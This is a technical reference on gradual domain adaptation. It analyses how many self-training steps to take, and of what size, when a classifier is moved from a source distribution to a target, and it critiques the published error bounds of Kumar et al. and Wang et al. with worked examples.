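# How many steps, how large, and along which path: adapting a classifier gradually from one distribution to another

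## Adapting a classifier in steps

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten numerals. It learns from labelled examples, and it usually does well on new inputs from the same distribution and worse on inputs from a different one. Distributions drift because sensors age, road conditions change, and the signals that reach a brain-machine interface can change within a day. Collecting new labels after each change is often impractical.

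Unsupervised domain adaptation adapts a classifier to a new distribution, the target, when the only labels come from the old one, the source. (A "domain" is a distribution that data come from.) Gradual domain adaptation also uses unlabelled examples from intermediate domains between source and target, so the classifier can adapt to a large shift in several small steps.

### Why one jump fails

Suppose we have labeled images of upright digits and want to classify digits rotated by 60 degrees, for which we have only unlabeled images. The obvious approach is self-training, where we use the upright classifier to label the rotated digits and then train a new classifier on those labels. Labels that one classifier assigns to train the next are called pseudo-labels.

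The labels a classifier assigns to the target data can be mostly wrong. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a network on digits rotated by at most 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It classified 31.9% of them correctly, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing, but a new network trained on such labels learns mostly from mistakes. Repeated self-training on the target raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

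A one-dimensional example shows why the size of a shift matters. Suppose the examples of class A are at −1 and those of class B are at +1, with the boundary at 0. If every example shifts 3 units to the right, the classes move to 2 and 4. The old boundary then assigns every example to class B, so the labels give no information about where the two classes divide.

If everything instead slides by half a unit, the classes sit at −0.5 and 1.5, and the old boundary still labels every example correctly. A new classifier then places its boundary midway between the two labelled groups, at 0.5. After the next half unit, the classes are at 0 and 2, the labels are again all correct, and the boundary moves to 1. Six such steps bring the classes to 2 and 4 and the boundary to 3, with no errors and no new human labels. This works because each slide is shorter than the margin, the distance between the examples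 and the boundary, which is 1 here. A first slide of 1.5 would have carried class A across the boundary.

Real classes overlap and samples are finite, so some pseudo-labels are wrong in every round, and these errors make the number of steps matter.

### Gradual self-training

Kumar and colleagues turned the idea into a simple algorithm, gradual self-training:

1. Train a classifier $h_0$ on the labelled source examples.
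2. For $t = 1$ to $T$, take the unlabelled examples $S_t$ from domain $t$, label each of them with $h_{t-1}$, and fit a new classifier $h_t$ to those labels.
3. Use $h_T$ on the target.

In symbols, the second step is

$$h_t = \arg\min_f \sum_{x \in S_t} \ell(f(x), h_{t-1}(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function, which penalises disagreement between the new classifier's output and the pseudo-label. Domain $T$ is the target itself, so $T$ steps involve $T-1$ intermediate domains, and $T = 1$ is the single jump. True labels enter only once, at the start.

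Newer methods still build on the loop. *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) follows it domain by domain, but uses $n$ for the number of domains. In this report, $n$ is always the number of unlabelled examples per step, and $N = nT$ is the total.

Even well-chosen steps can produce a bad result if the fitting step doesn't force the classifier to change. The old classifier already agrees perfectly with its own labels, so a procedure that requires only agreement can return it unchanged. In the toy case, the boundary moved because the new classifier had to sit midway between the groups. With neural networks, the classifier is pushed to change by regularisation (constraints on the fit that discourage extreme solutions) and by "hard" pseudo-labels, which commit to one class where "soft" ones keep the classifier's probabilities. In one comparison on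 rotated digits, Kumar and colleagues reached 83.8% accuracy with both, 45.8% without regularisation and 44.1% with soft labels. The gap between fitting with and without regularisation stayed wide when they increased the number of images from 2,000 to 20,000.

### Measuring a step

To compare one large step with several small ones we need a distance between distributions. The usual choice in this field is the Wasserstein distance. Picture one distribution as a heap of earth and the other as the heap we want to end up with. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each place to each other place. $W_1$ is the average distance that the earth travels under the cheapest plan. $W_2$ squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which gives long moves more weight. For any $p \geq 1$ the definition is

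$$W_p(\mu, \nu) = \left( \inf_\gamma \int d(x,y)^p \, d\gamma(x,y) \right)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that turn $\mu$ into $\nu$ and $d(x,y)$ is the distance from $x$ to $y$. $W_\infty$ drops the average altogether. As *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance* (2025) defines it for discrete masses, it is the longest single move under the plan that keeps this longest move as short as possible.

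Take a hundred equal point masses, all at 0 on a line, and move them all to 1. Every mass travels one unit, so $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_\infty$ all equal 1. Now change the destination of a single mass from 1 to 10:

| | All masses at 1 | 99 at 1, one at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | 1 | 1.09 |
| $W_2$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| $W_\infty$ | 1 | 10 |

In the example, one outlier in a hundred raises $W_1$ by 9% and multiplies $W_\infty$ by ten. The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives $W_\infty$ as its limit. A guarantee that requires small steps in $W_\infty$ therefore places a stricter condition on the data than one that requires small steps in $W_1$.

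The two main lines of theory measure the distance between distributions differently. Kumar and colleagues compute $W_\infty$ separately within each class and take the larger value. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, allow $W_p$ for any $p \geq 1$ and object that a few outliers can make $W_\infty$ unbounded for two distributions that otherwise look close. This objection seems fair for real data, where one badly scanned photograph would dominate the measurement.

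But $W_1$ measures only the average distance moved, so it can be the same for many short moves and a few long ones. Suppose two equal masses at 0 and 1 must end up at 1 and 2. We can move each mass by one unit, or leave the mass at 1 where it is and move the other from 0 to 2. The average distance is 1 either way, so both plans are optimal under $W_1$, while only the two short moves are optimal under $W_2$ and $W_\infty$. The difference matters a good deal for self-training, because an example that moves a little probably stays on the correct side of the old boundary and one that moves a long way may not. Kumar and colleagues conclude that gradual self-training helps when most of the distribution shifts by a small amount, and may not help when a small fraction shifts a long way.

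With a distance in hand, the remaining quantities follow. If $\mu_0$ is the source and $\mu_T$ the target, then

- the step size is $\Delta_t = W_p(\mu_{t-1}, \mu_t)$, with $\Delta$ for the average over all steps;
- the path length is the sum of the step sizes, which equals $T\Delta$;
- $D = W_p(\mu_0, \mu_T)$ is the direct distance from source to target.

By the triangle inequality, which holds for any chain of domains, no path can be shorter than $D$. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) applies the inequality to a chain of engineering models from a simplified bridge to a simplified aeroplane. On a line, a point mass that goes from 0 to 3 by way of 1 and 2 covers a path of length 3, which equals $D$. If it goes by way of 5, the path length is 7. The shortest paths run along a Wasserstein geodesic. If such a path has $T$ equal steps, each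 has size $D/T$, so doubling the number of steps halves their size. A path with detours has a larger average step for the same $T$.

In applications, nobody can calculate $\Delta$ exactly as Wang and colleagues define it, because their definition covers inputs and labels jointly and the labels are missing. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that there is a feature space (an internal representation of the inputs) in which the relation between features and labels is the same in every domain. Under this assumption, the distance between the unlabelled feature distributions is enough. It is hard to check whether a given network's features satisfy the assumption without target labels.

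### Fewer large steps or many small ones

Larger steps give worse pseudo-labels, which is a reason to take many small ones. But each step adds a round of estimation from a finite sample, using labels that contain the errors of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues show that even when the distribution does not change, one round of self-training can double a classifier's loss, and they bound the loss after $T$ rounds by $T+1$ times the initial loss.

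More steps have a second benefit. He et al. point out that while the accumulated error grows in proportion to $T$, so does the number of examples the procedure has used, $nT$. This benefit depends on an assumption about where the data come from, and there are two cases to distinguish.

In one case, $n$ is fixed and each additional step comes with a new batch of $n$ unlabelled examples, so the total $N$ grows with $T$. This case applies when someone can collect a new batch at each additional point along the path. It also applies to the experiments by Wang and colleagues, who hold $n$ fixed while varying $T$.

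In the other case $N$ is fixed, as it is for any archive, so more steps mean smaller batches, $n = N/T$. He et al. divide 14,000 yearbook photographs into 7 intermediate domains of 2,000 each. With 14 domains, each would have 1,000.

The sampling error of one round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples per round. If we assume, as a simplification, that the errors of successive rounds add up, the total is proportional to $T/\sqrt{n}$. Going from 6 steps of 7,000 examples to 42 steps makes each step on a direct path seven times shorter, whether we fix $n$ or the total number of examples $N$. With $n$ fixed at 7,000, the accumulated sampling error grows 7 times and the procedure uses 294,000 examples. With $N$ fixed at 42,000, each round has only 1,000 examples and the accumulated error grows about 18.5 times ($7^{3/2}$). The same reduction in step size therefore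 adds much more sampling error when $N$ is fixed, so a recommended value of $T$ is of little use unless we know which of the two was fixed.

Generated intermediate domains do not fit neatly into either case. Work by He and colleagues also constructs artificial domains by interpolating between examples from two existing domains. Adding such a domain does not take examples away from the others, but its points are not new observations and should not count as fresh data.

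Experiments show different patterns as $T$ grows. Wang and colleagues found that, with $n$ fixed, target error first fell and then rose. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), accuracy improved with more intermediate domains and then levelled off.

### The four usual datasets

Most experiments on gradual self-training use some of the same four datasets, with splits that vary from paper to paper.

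- Rotated MNIST consists of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at various angles. Kumar and colleagues use 0 to 5 degrees as the source and 55 to 60 as the target, and show each image at one angle only, so that training cannot follow a single image around. Wang and colleagues take 5,000 upright images as the source, 42,000 at angles between 0 and 60 degrees for the intermediate domains, and 10,000 at exactly 60 as the target. He and colleagues stop at 45 degrees and use the same 50,000 images at both ends.
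- Color-Shift MNIST, which Wang and colleagues made themselves, keeps the digits upright and adds a constant to every pixel. Source pixels run from 0 to 1 and target pixels from 1 to 2, with intermediate domains in between. The shapes do not change.
- Portraits contains photographs of US high school seniors from yearbooks of 1905 to 2013, in date order, and the task is to classify gender. Kumar and colleagues use the first 2,000 images as the source (1905 to 1935), the next 14,000 for the intermediate domains and the following 2,000 as the target (1969 to 1973). Wang and colleagues go from 1905–1930 to 2010–2013.
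- Cover Type is a table of forest plots with 54 features each, and the task is to predict the type of forest. The plots are in order of distance to water: the nearest 50,000 form the source, the next 400,000 the intermediate domains and the farthest 50,000 the target.

In the two MNIST datasets, the experimenter sets the shift and can space it evenly. In the other two, date and distance to water stand in for a shift that nobody controls, and equal numbers of examples may not give equal steps. For example, in Kumar and colleagues' Portraits split, the first 2,000 photographs cover thirty years and the last 2,000 cover about four.

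### When the model changes instead of the data

The same question about steps comes up when a weak model labels data for a stronger one. The inputs may stay the same throughout, in which case the gap is between the models. If the gap is large, the strong model trains on many mistakes. Bootstrapping uses a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. This makes each gap smaller but adds rounds of training on imperfect labels. When the inputs do not change, $W_p$ between input distributions is zero, so any rule about step size needs a different measure of the gap.

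## How large one step may be

In the sliding example, each slide had to be shorter than the margin, or a whole class would have crossed the old boundary. Kumar, Ma and Liang proved a version of this rule that allows for overlapping classes, an imperfect starting classifier and finite samples, which was the first guarantee for gradual self-training. It guarantees that the classifier's error grows by at most a known factor in a step, but only if the step is shorter than the margin.

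### Margin, loss and shift

Kumar and colleagues consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ for each input $x$ and predicts the sign of the score. The length of $w$ is at most $R$, so moving an input by one unit changes its score by at most $R$. In the published version, they extend the result to any non-linear classifier whose score has this property.

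They measure error with the ramp loss. Multiply the score by the true label to get $m$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is then

$$r(m) = \min(\max(1-m, 0), 1).$$

The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a correct one with $m \geq 1$, and between 0 and 1 for a correct one with $m < 1$. Since the score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance in the input, an example with zero loss lies at least $1/R$ from the boundary. Minimizing the loss therefore encourages a margin of $1/R$, in the same units as the inputs.

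The theorem also makes four assumptions about the data:

- Each domain has some classifier with a loss of at most $\alpha^*$, which may be a different classifier in each domain.
- The proportions of the two classes stay the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average (their mean squared length is at most $B^2$).
- Within each class, the $W_\infty$ distance between consecutive domains is at most $\Delta$, and $\Delta < 1/R$.

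The last assumption limits how far any single example may move.

### What one step costs

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the old classifier's loss on the old domain and $L_{\text{new}}$ the new classifier's loss on the new one. With $n$ unlabelled examples from the new domain, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{new}} \leq \frac{2}{1-R\Delta}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

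The second term is the lowest loss any classifier in the family can reach on the new domain, and the third is the sampling error. The first term depends on the step size, and the proof shows where it comes from.

When an example moves by at most $\Delta$, its score changes by at most $R\Delta$. The old classifier can therefore mislabel it after the move only if $m$ was at most $R\Delta$ before. Any such example already had a loss of at least $1 - R\Delta$, so these examples make up at most $L_{\text{old}}/(1-R\Delta)$ of the data. If the old loss is 0.02 and $R\Delta$ is 0.5, at most 4% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The limit rises to 20% when $R\Delta$ is 0.9 and to 100% when it is 0.98.

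The 2 in the numerator appears because the wrong labels do damage twice. They can make the best classifier for the new domain look worse than it is, and they can make the classifier that training selects look better than it is. (The preprint's appendix states its lemma about wrong labels with an extra factor of 2. The proof of the lemma doesn't need it, and the theorem follows from the version without it.)

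As $R\Delta$ approaches 1, the factor grows without bound. At $R\Delta = 1$, an example with zero loss can reach the boundary in one step, so a low loss on the old domain no longer limits the number of wrong labels on the new one.

### A perfect classifier that falls to 0%

Kumar and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example in two dimensions. They set $R = 1$, so the margin is 1, and put each class at a single point:

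| Domain | Class +1 | Class −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Intermediate | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) |
| Target | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) |

Suppose the source classifier uses only the second coordinate and predicts +1 when that coordinate is positive. It classifies both source points correctly, with a full margin and zero loss. On the target, the second coordinate has changed sign in both classes, so the classifier gets both points wrong. Self-training directly on the target leaves accuracy at 0%, because the pseudo-labels are all reversed and a new classifier can fit them perfectly.

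The direct jump has length 4/3, which exceeds the ceiling of 1. The two smaller steps have length 2/3 each. On the intermediate domain, the source classifier still labels both points correctly, but its scores are only 1/3 and −1/3, so its loss is no longer zero. Retraining turns the boundary until both points have a full margin again. Every classifier with this margin gives more weight to the first coordinate than to the second and labels both target points correctly.

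In this setting, raising the limit on step size requires additional assumptions. If we move the source points directly to (1, −0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the step is 1.01 and the same source classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

Longer steps are not always harmful, though. A classifier that used the first coordinate would have been correct in all three domains, however far the points slid along the second. $\Delta$ measures movement in every direction, but only movement towards the boundary is harmful. Kumar and colleagues note that choosing the source classifier with the widest margin does not solve the problem, because that choice fails in a simple extension of the example.

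Adaptation can fail even with short steps if the loss function is unsuitable. The more popular hinge loss, $\max(1-m, 0)$, has no upper limit, so a few distant outliers can dominate the fit. In another example with steps of 2/3, a small group of mislabelled outliers holds the boundary in place under the hinge loss, and accuracy again falls to 0% after two steps. The ramp loss prevents this by capping the loss on each example at 1. Kumar and colleagues concede that the hinge loss tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimise.

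### Chaining the steps

Write $\beta = 2/(1-R\Delta)$ for the one-step factor and $\alpha_0$ for the loss on the source. If each of $T$ steps brings $n$ fresh unlabelled examples, applying the theorem $T$ times gives

$$L_T \leq \beta^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The source loss is multiplied by $\beta$ only $T$ times. The extra power of $\beta$ covers the other two terms, which are added at every step and multiplied by $\beta$ at each later one. The loss stays at zero for any number of steps if the source classifier has zero loss, every domain is perfectly separable, and the data are unlimited. Otherwise, the bound grows exponentially with $T$.

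The error itself can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a case on a line, again with $R = 1$ and the boundary at 0. The negative class is at −10, and the positive class is at about 1, except for a few examples at −0.1 that the classifier mislabels. A small batch of positive examples moves from 1 to 0.5 and then to −0.1, followed by a batch twice as large, and so on. The mislabelled examples at −0.1 always outnumber the moving batch, so retraining leaves the boundary where it is. The error soon roughly doubles every two steps, until the classifier mislabels half of all examples. A single classifier with its boundary at −5 would have been correct throughout.

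Kumar and colleagues call their analysis tight because of this case, which seems right for the exponential form but not for the rate. Doubling every two steps is growth by a factor of about 1.4 per step, while the bound allows a factor of 5 for a step of length 0.6, the longest in this case.

The path is also strangely roundabout. No example moves more than 1.2 in total, so two steps of 0.6 could cover the whole shift. Suppose the entire positive class moves together, half the distance in each step. After the first step, the class outweighs the stragglers (as long as they are less than half of it), so retraining moves the boundary to the left of −0.1 and the error falls to zero. The case therefore proves that errors can multiply along a roundabout path, but not whether they can along a direct one.

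### The best step under the exponential bound

Longer steps increase $\beta$, and more steps multiply by it more often, so even this bound has a best step size. The arithmetic below is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. It follows only the multiplication of the source loss, $\beta^T$, and leaves out the sampling term, so it makes no difference here whether each step brings fresh data or a fixed total is divided. It also assumes equal steps along a shortest path, so that $\Delta = D/T$. The total factor is then

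$$\left(\frac{2}{1 - RD/T}\right)^T.$$

Take a target three margins away, $RD = 3$:

| Steps $T$ | $R\Delta$ | Factor per step | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | not covered |
| 4 | 0.75 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.86 | about 36,000 |

Five steps are best. For the general case, write $x = R\Delta$, so that $T = RD/x$. The logarithm of the total factor is

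$$RD \cdot \frac{\ln\big(2/(1-x)\big)}{x}.$$

The distance appears only as a multiplier, so the best $x$ is the same for every distance. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln(2/(1-x)) = x/(1-x)$, which holds at $x \approx 0.63$. The best step is therefore about $0.63/R$, or a little under two thirds of the margin, apart from rounding to a whole number of steps. At this step size, the total factor is about $14.6^{RD}$. A target twice as far away needs twice as many steps, which squares the total factor.

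With the full exponent $T+1$, the best step for $RD = 3$ is slightly shorter, about $0.56/R$, and the best whole number of steps is still five.

This bound is too loose to use for choosing a number of steps. The ramp loss never exceeds 1, so a factor of 3,125 is informative only when the source loss is below 0.032%. The full bound for five steps has a factor of $5^6 = 15{,}625$, which also applies to the sampling term. Even with zero source loss, and ignoring the part of that term that contains $B$, each step would need about 2.6 billion fresh examples, or about 13 billion in total, to bring the bound below 1 at 95% confidence.

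Wang and colleagues call the exponential bound vacuous once $T$ is even moderately large, and their own bound grows only linearly with $T$. Real classifiers also do much better than the exponential bound guarantees. For twenty steps, its factor is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million, but Kumar and colleagues rotated digits through twenty steps of 3 degrees and still classified 87 to 93% of them correctly.

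The value 0.63 also depends heavily on the 2 in the numerator. If the 2 were a 1, the total factor would fall steadily towards $e^{RD}$ as $T$ grew, so more steps would always be better. The 2 is too large for very short steps. With no shift, it gives a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ over ten rounds, while the separate result for an unchanging distribution limits the loss to 11 times its initial value. The ceiling of $1/R$ is more reliable than the best step of $0.63/R$, because there are counterexamples just above the ceiling.

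### Ceilings without the exponential growth

Under stronger assumptions about the classes, error need not grow with the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues study two round Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where the length of $\mu$ is always at least $b$. If the starting classifier is close to the best one, the centres move by at most $b/4$ per step and unlabelled data are unlimited, the procedure recovers the best classifier in every domain. The proof assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of its objective near the previous classifier, but Kumar and colleagues don't show that self-training finds this minimum.

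Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also change the algorithm. Their method trains each classifier against the worst distribution from a known family within a given distance of the current one. For Gaussian classes with a fixed spread $\sigma$ and centres at least $L$ from the midpoint, they allow steps of up to $L/3$, measured by the average move rather than the longest. The error then stays below $e^{-L^2/(18\sigma^2)}$ for any number of steps. They attribute the limit on step size to the risk that the two Gaussians swap places, which would make it impossible to track which class is which.

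The guarantee is loose: at $L = 6\sigma$ it permits an error of 13.5%, while the best classifier would make about one mistake in a billion. But it doesn't worsen as the chain gets longer. The finite-sample version requires on the order of $dT\log T$ examples from each domain, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $T$ is the number of steps. Adding steps therefore increases both the number of domains and the examples needed from each, which is a serious problem when the total number of examples is fixed.

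Saberi and colleagues show that without the restriction to a known family, here the Gaussians, the error can again grow exponentially. They trace the difference to how quickly the worst-case loss rises with the size of the allowed shift. If it rises slowly enough, each step removes more of the error carried over from earlier steps than it adds, and the total stays bounded; otherwise, errors compound.

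All three analyses limit the step size to a fraction or multiple of the separation between the classes, but not all of them have an error bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar and colleagues wrote that a better bound would need either more assumptions or a different algorithm, and they thought a different algorithm alone was unlikely to be enough. Saberi and colleagues later used a different algorithm and added assumptions.

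### Estimating R and the step size

To apply the ceiling to real data, we need values for both $R$ and $\Delta$, which are hard to obtain. Their units don't matter, because doubling all the inputs doubles $\Delta$ and halves the $R$ of an equivalent classifier.

For a linear classifier, $R$ is a limit on the weights, and the user can choose it. A smaller $R$ allows longer steps but requires a wider margin, and if the data don't have one, $\alpha^*$ rises. For a neural network, we usually have only an upper estimate of $R$, such as the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input. This estimate can be far above the true value, which makes the ceiling on step size far too low.

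The theorem measures $\Delta$ within each class, but the later domains have no labels. A distance computed without labels can underestimate $\Delta$ but never overestimate it. For example, if two classes at −1 and +1 swap places, each class has moved by 2, but the unlabelled data look the same. An unlabelled measurement can therefore show that a step is too long, but not that it is short enough. Using pseudo-labels instead is circular, because we can trust them only if we already know that the step is short.

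Even when the labels are available, $W_\infty$ can be infinite for a small change. If a Gaussian class keeps its centre and its standard deviation grows by 1%, points far out in the tail must move arbitrarily far. The theorem then covers no step at all, although the change would hardly affect self-training.

Color-Shift MNIST is a rare case in which we can calculate the distance exactly. Each image has 784 pixels, and adding 1 to all of them moves every image by $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier for two of the digits had a margin of 4. Then $RD = 7$, so the theorem requires at least eight steps. The total factor in its bound is smallest at eleven steps, where it is about 140 million.

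*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a bound that avoids the ceiling but still depends on quantities that are hard to measure. The added error depends on how fast the loss and the classifier's output can change, multiplied by the total amount the data move and the labels change along the path. Measuring the label change again requires labels that the later domains don't have. The total also doesn't show whether any one step is below $1/R$.

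## The number of steps that error bounds recommend

The exponential bound grows so fast with the number of steps that it can't explain why people take many of them. By 2022, several groups had found that a moderately large number of steps worked best. Wang and colleagues wanted a theory that agreed with those findings, and proved a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps. They used it to derive a formula for the best number of steps, but taken literally, the formula always gives less than one.

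### The linear bound

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the source classifier's error on the source and $\varepsilon_T$ the final classifier's error on the target. If each of the $T$ steps brings $n$ fresh unlabelled examples, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_T \leq \varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

The $O$ leaves out constant factors, and the $\tilde{O}$ leaves out logarithms as well. The terms after the source error are:

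- $T\Delta$, the path length. It depends on the sum of the steps and not on the size of any one of them.
- $T/\sqrt{n}$, the sampling error of one round, added up over $T$ rounds.
- $1/\sqrt{nT}$, the sampling error one would expect from a single sample containing all $nT$ examples. This is the only term that shrinks as $T$ grows, so any argument for taking more steps has to come from here.

The theorem covers two classes and inputs scaled to a length of at most 1. As in the work of Kumar and colleagues, the classifier's score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance in the input. The loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the score or the label, which allows many losses besides the ramp loss. The family of classifiers must also have a limited ability to fit random labels, with a Rademacher complexity of at most $B/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem sets no upper limit on the step size.

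### How the errors add up

The proof starts with a lemma about a single classifier $h$ on two domains $\mu$ and $\nu$:

$$|\varepsilon_\mu(h) - \varepsilon_\nu(h)| \leq \rho\sqrt{R^2+1}\; W_p(\mu,\nu).$$

To see why, we can pair the examples of $\mu$ with those of $\nu$ according to the optimal transport plan. If the two inputs in a pair are close, their scores are close, and if the labels are close too, so are the losses. Averaging over all pairs bounds the difference in expected loss by a constant times $W_1$, and $W_1$ is never larger than $W_p$. The distance covers inputs and labels jointly, so an example whose label changes counts as having moved even if its input stays the same.

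The next result compares the new classifier on the new domain with the old classifier on the old one. Its proof has four steps:

1. The new classifier's error on the new domain is close to its error on the $n$ examples drawn from that domain.
2. On those examples, the new classifier gives the same outputs as the old one, so their errors there are equal.
3. The old classifier's error on the examples is close to its error on the whole new domain.
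4. By the lemma, that error is close to the old classifier's error on the old domain.

Steps 1 and 3 each cost something of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and step 4 costs a constant times the step size. Doing this for $T$ rounds gives

$$\varepsilon_T \leq \varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

which is the full bound without its last term. The old error is never multiplied by anything, so the growth is linear instead of exponential.

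Step 2 holds for soft labels without regularisation, provided that the loss is smallest only for an exact match, because the old classifier already fits its own labels perfectly. But in Kumar and colleagues' comparison on rotated digits, self-training worked well only with both regularisation and hard labels. The proof therefore rules out by assumption the changes to the boundary that make gradual self-training useful.

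### Where the last term comes from

Wang and colleagues were not satisfied with the shorter bound because it rises with every added step, even when the path length stays the same. They say this contradicts the experiments, which is not quite right, since an upper limit on the error can rise while the error itself falls. But a bound that only rises cannot be used to choose an intermediate number of steps, so they looked for a term that falls as steps are added.

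They found it in online learning, the study of learners that receive data in sequence. Results in that field bound a classifier's error at the end of a sequence by its average error over the sequence plus two corrections. The first, a discrepancy, measures how much a classifier's error at the end can exceed the average. The lemma bounds this discrepancy by a constant times the path length. The second correction is a sampling term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

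If each domain counts as one round, the sampling term is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, however many examples each domain contains. Wang and colleagues therefore count each example as a round. They imagine a buffer that holds $n$ examples. When it is full, the classifier retrains on them and the buffer is emptied. The algorithm is the same, but the number of rounds rises from $T$ to $nT$, and the sampling term becomes $1/\sqrt{nT}$.

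In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe this step as treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true labels. The same idea appears in He and colleagues' effective sample size, which grows with $nT$. This seems generous, because each classifier is trained on only the $n$ examples in the buffer, and earlier examples influence it only through the labels that the previous classifier assigns. A thousand more photographs labelled by the same mistaken classifier provide less information about the true labels than a thousand correctly labelled ones would.

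A more basic difficulty is that the online argument only loosens a bound on the target error that the proof already has. To bound the average error over the sequence, the proof first bounds $\varepsilon_T$ itself, using the shorter inequality above. It then adds the discrepancy and the sampling term. The first bound is valid without the term that falls with $T$, which enters only through these additions.

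### The formula for the best number

To find the best $T$, Wang and colleagues replace $\Delta$ by a cap $\Delta_{\max}$ on the average step size, set all constants to one and drop the logarithms. That leaves

$$f(T) = T\Delta_{\max} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}.$$

Its derivative is

$$f'(T) = \Delta_{\max} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\,T^{-3/2},$$

and setting this to zero gives

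$$T^* = \left(\frac{1}{2(1+\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{n})}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The denominator is always greater than 2, so $T^*$ is below $(1/2)^{2/3}$, or about 0.63. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a cap of 0.05, $T^*$ is 0.33. Since $f$ only rises after its minimum, the best whole number of steps is one.

Wang and colleagues note that this value may be unachievable, because $T$ steps of average size $\Delta_{\max}$ must cover at least the direct distance $D$. They therefore take the larger of $D/\Delta_{\max}$ and $T^*$. But $T^*$ can be larger only when $D/\Delta_{\max}$ is below 0.63, and then the answer is one step anyway. In every other case, the rule gives $D/\Delta_{\max}$, rounded up. For $D = 0.5$ and a cap of 0.05, that is ten steps, the fewest of that size that can cover the distance.

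The cap therefore determines the number of steps, and the theorem doesn't supply a cap. If we raise the cap to 0.1, the rule gives five steps and the bound improves. Raising it to 0.5 gives one step and improves the bound again. Wang and colleagues read the formula as advice to use fewer intermediate domains when consecutive domains are far apart. But when the source and target are fixed, using fewer domains puts consecutive ones farther apart.

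The calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own, except where the text attributes them to a paper. The table gives the bound when each step brings 1,000 fresh examples and when 1,000 examples in total are divided among the steps. In both cases, the constants are set to one, the source error and the logarithms are ignored, and the domains lie along a shortest path, so that $T\Delta = D = 0.5$.

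| Steps $T$ | $n = 1{,}000$ per step | $N = 1{,}000$ in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.53 |

In the second column, the path length contributes 0.5 to every row. As the number of steps increases from one to ten, the last term falls from 0.032 to 0.010, while $T/\sqrt{n}$ rises from 0.032 to 0.32.

If the total $N$ is fixed, then $n = N/T$, so $T/\sqrt{n}$ becomes $T^{3/2}/\sqrt{N}$ and the last term becomes $1/\sqrt{N}$, which doesn't depend on $T$. No term in the bound then gets smaller when a second step is added. Different constants would not change this, and neither would the logarithms, which depend on $nT = N$. A different route would not change it either, because inserting a domain into an existing path never shortens the path.

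### Restoring the constants and logarithms

When each step brings fresh data, the best number of steps depends on the constants. Suppose the last term has a constant $c$ in front of it and $T/\sqrt{n}$ has a constant $b$. On a shortest path, the bound is then lowest at $T = (c/2b)^{2/3}$. Two steps give a lower bound than one only if $c$ is more than about 3.4 times $b$, and a best value of ten steps needs a ratio of about 63. Large ratios are possible, since the proof puts a factor of about 21 in front of the last term even when the loss never exceeds 1. The recommendation of a single step therefore follows from the published formula, in which every constant is one, and may not hold for other constants.

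The logarithms matter more. For a neural network with $L$ layers, the full bound contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\log nT)^{3L-2}}{nT}}.$$

Wang and colleagues used three-layer networks in their experiments, which makes the power 7. (The factors in their proof seem to multiply to a power of 10, which would make the bound even looser.) If $D$ stays at 0.5, $n$ at 1,000 fresh examples per step and all constants at one, the bound is about 28 for one step, 20 for 100 steps and 42 for 1,000, with its minimum at roughly 100 steps.

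A bound of 20 is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The position of its minimum is uninformative too, even though it looks like the best number of steps in a trade-off. The minimum arises because the logarithmic term starts out very large and falls slowly. The term even grows as data are added until the total reaches about 1,100 examples, and it stays above 1 until the total reaches about 2.1 billion.

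With a billion fresh examples per step, the bound's minimum becomes informative, at about 0.64 with roughly 1,200 steps. The shorter bound from the same proof, which lacks this term, gives 0.50 for a single step with the same data.

### Comparison with not adapting

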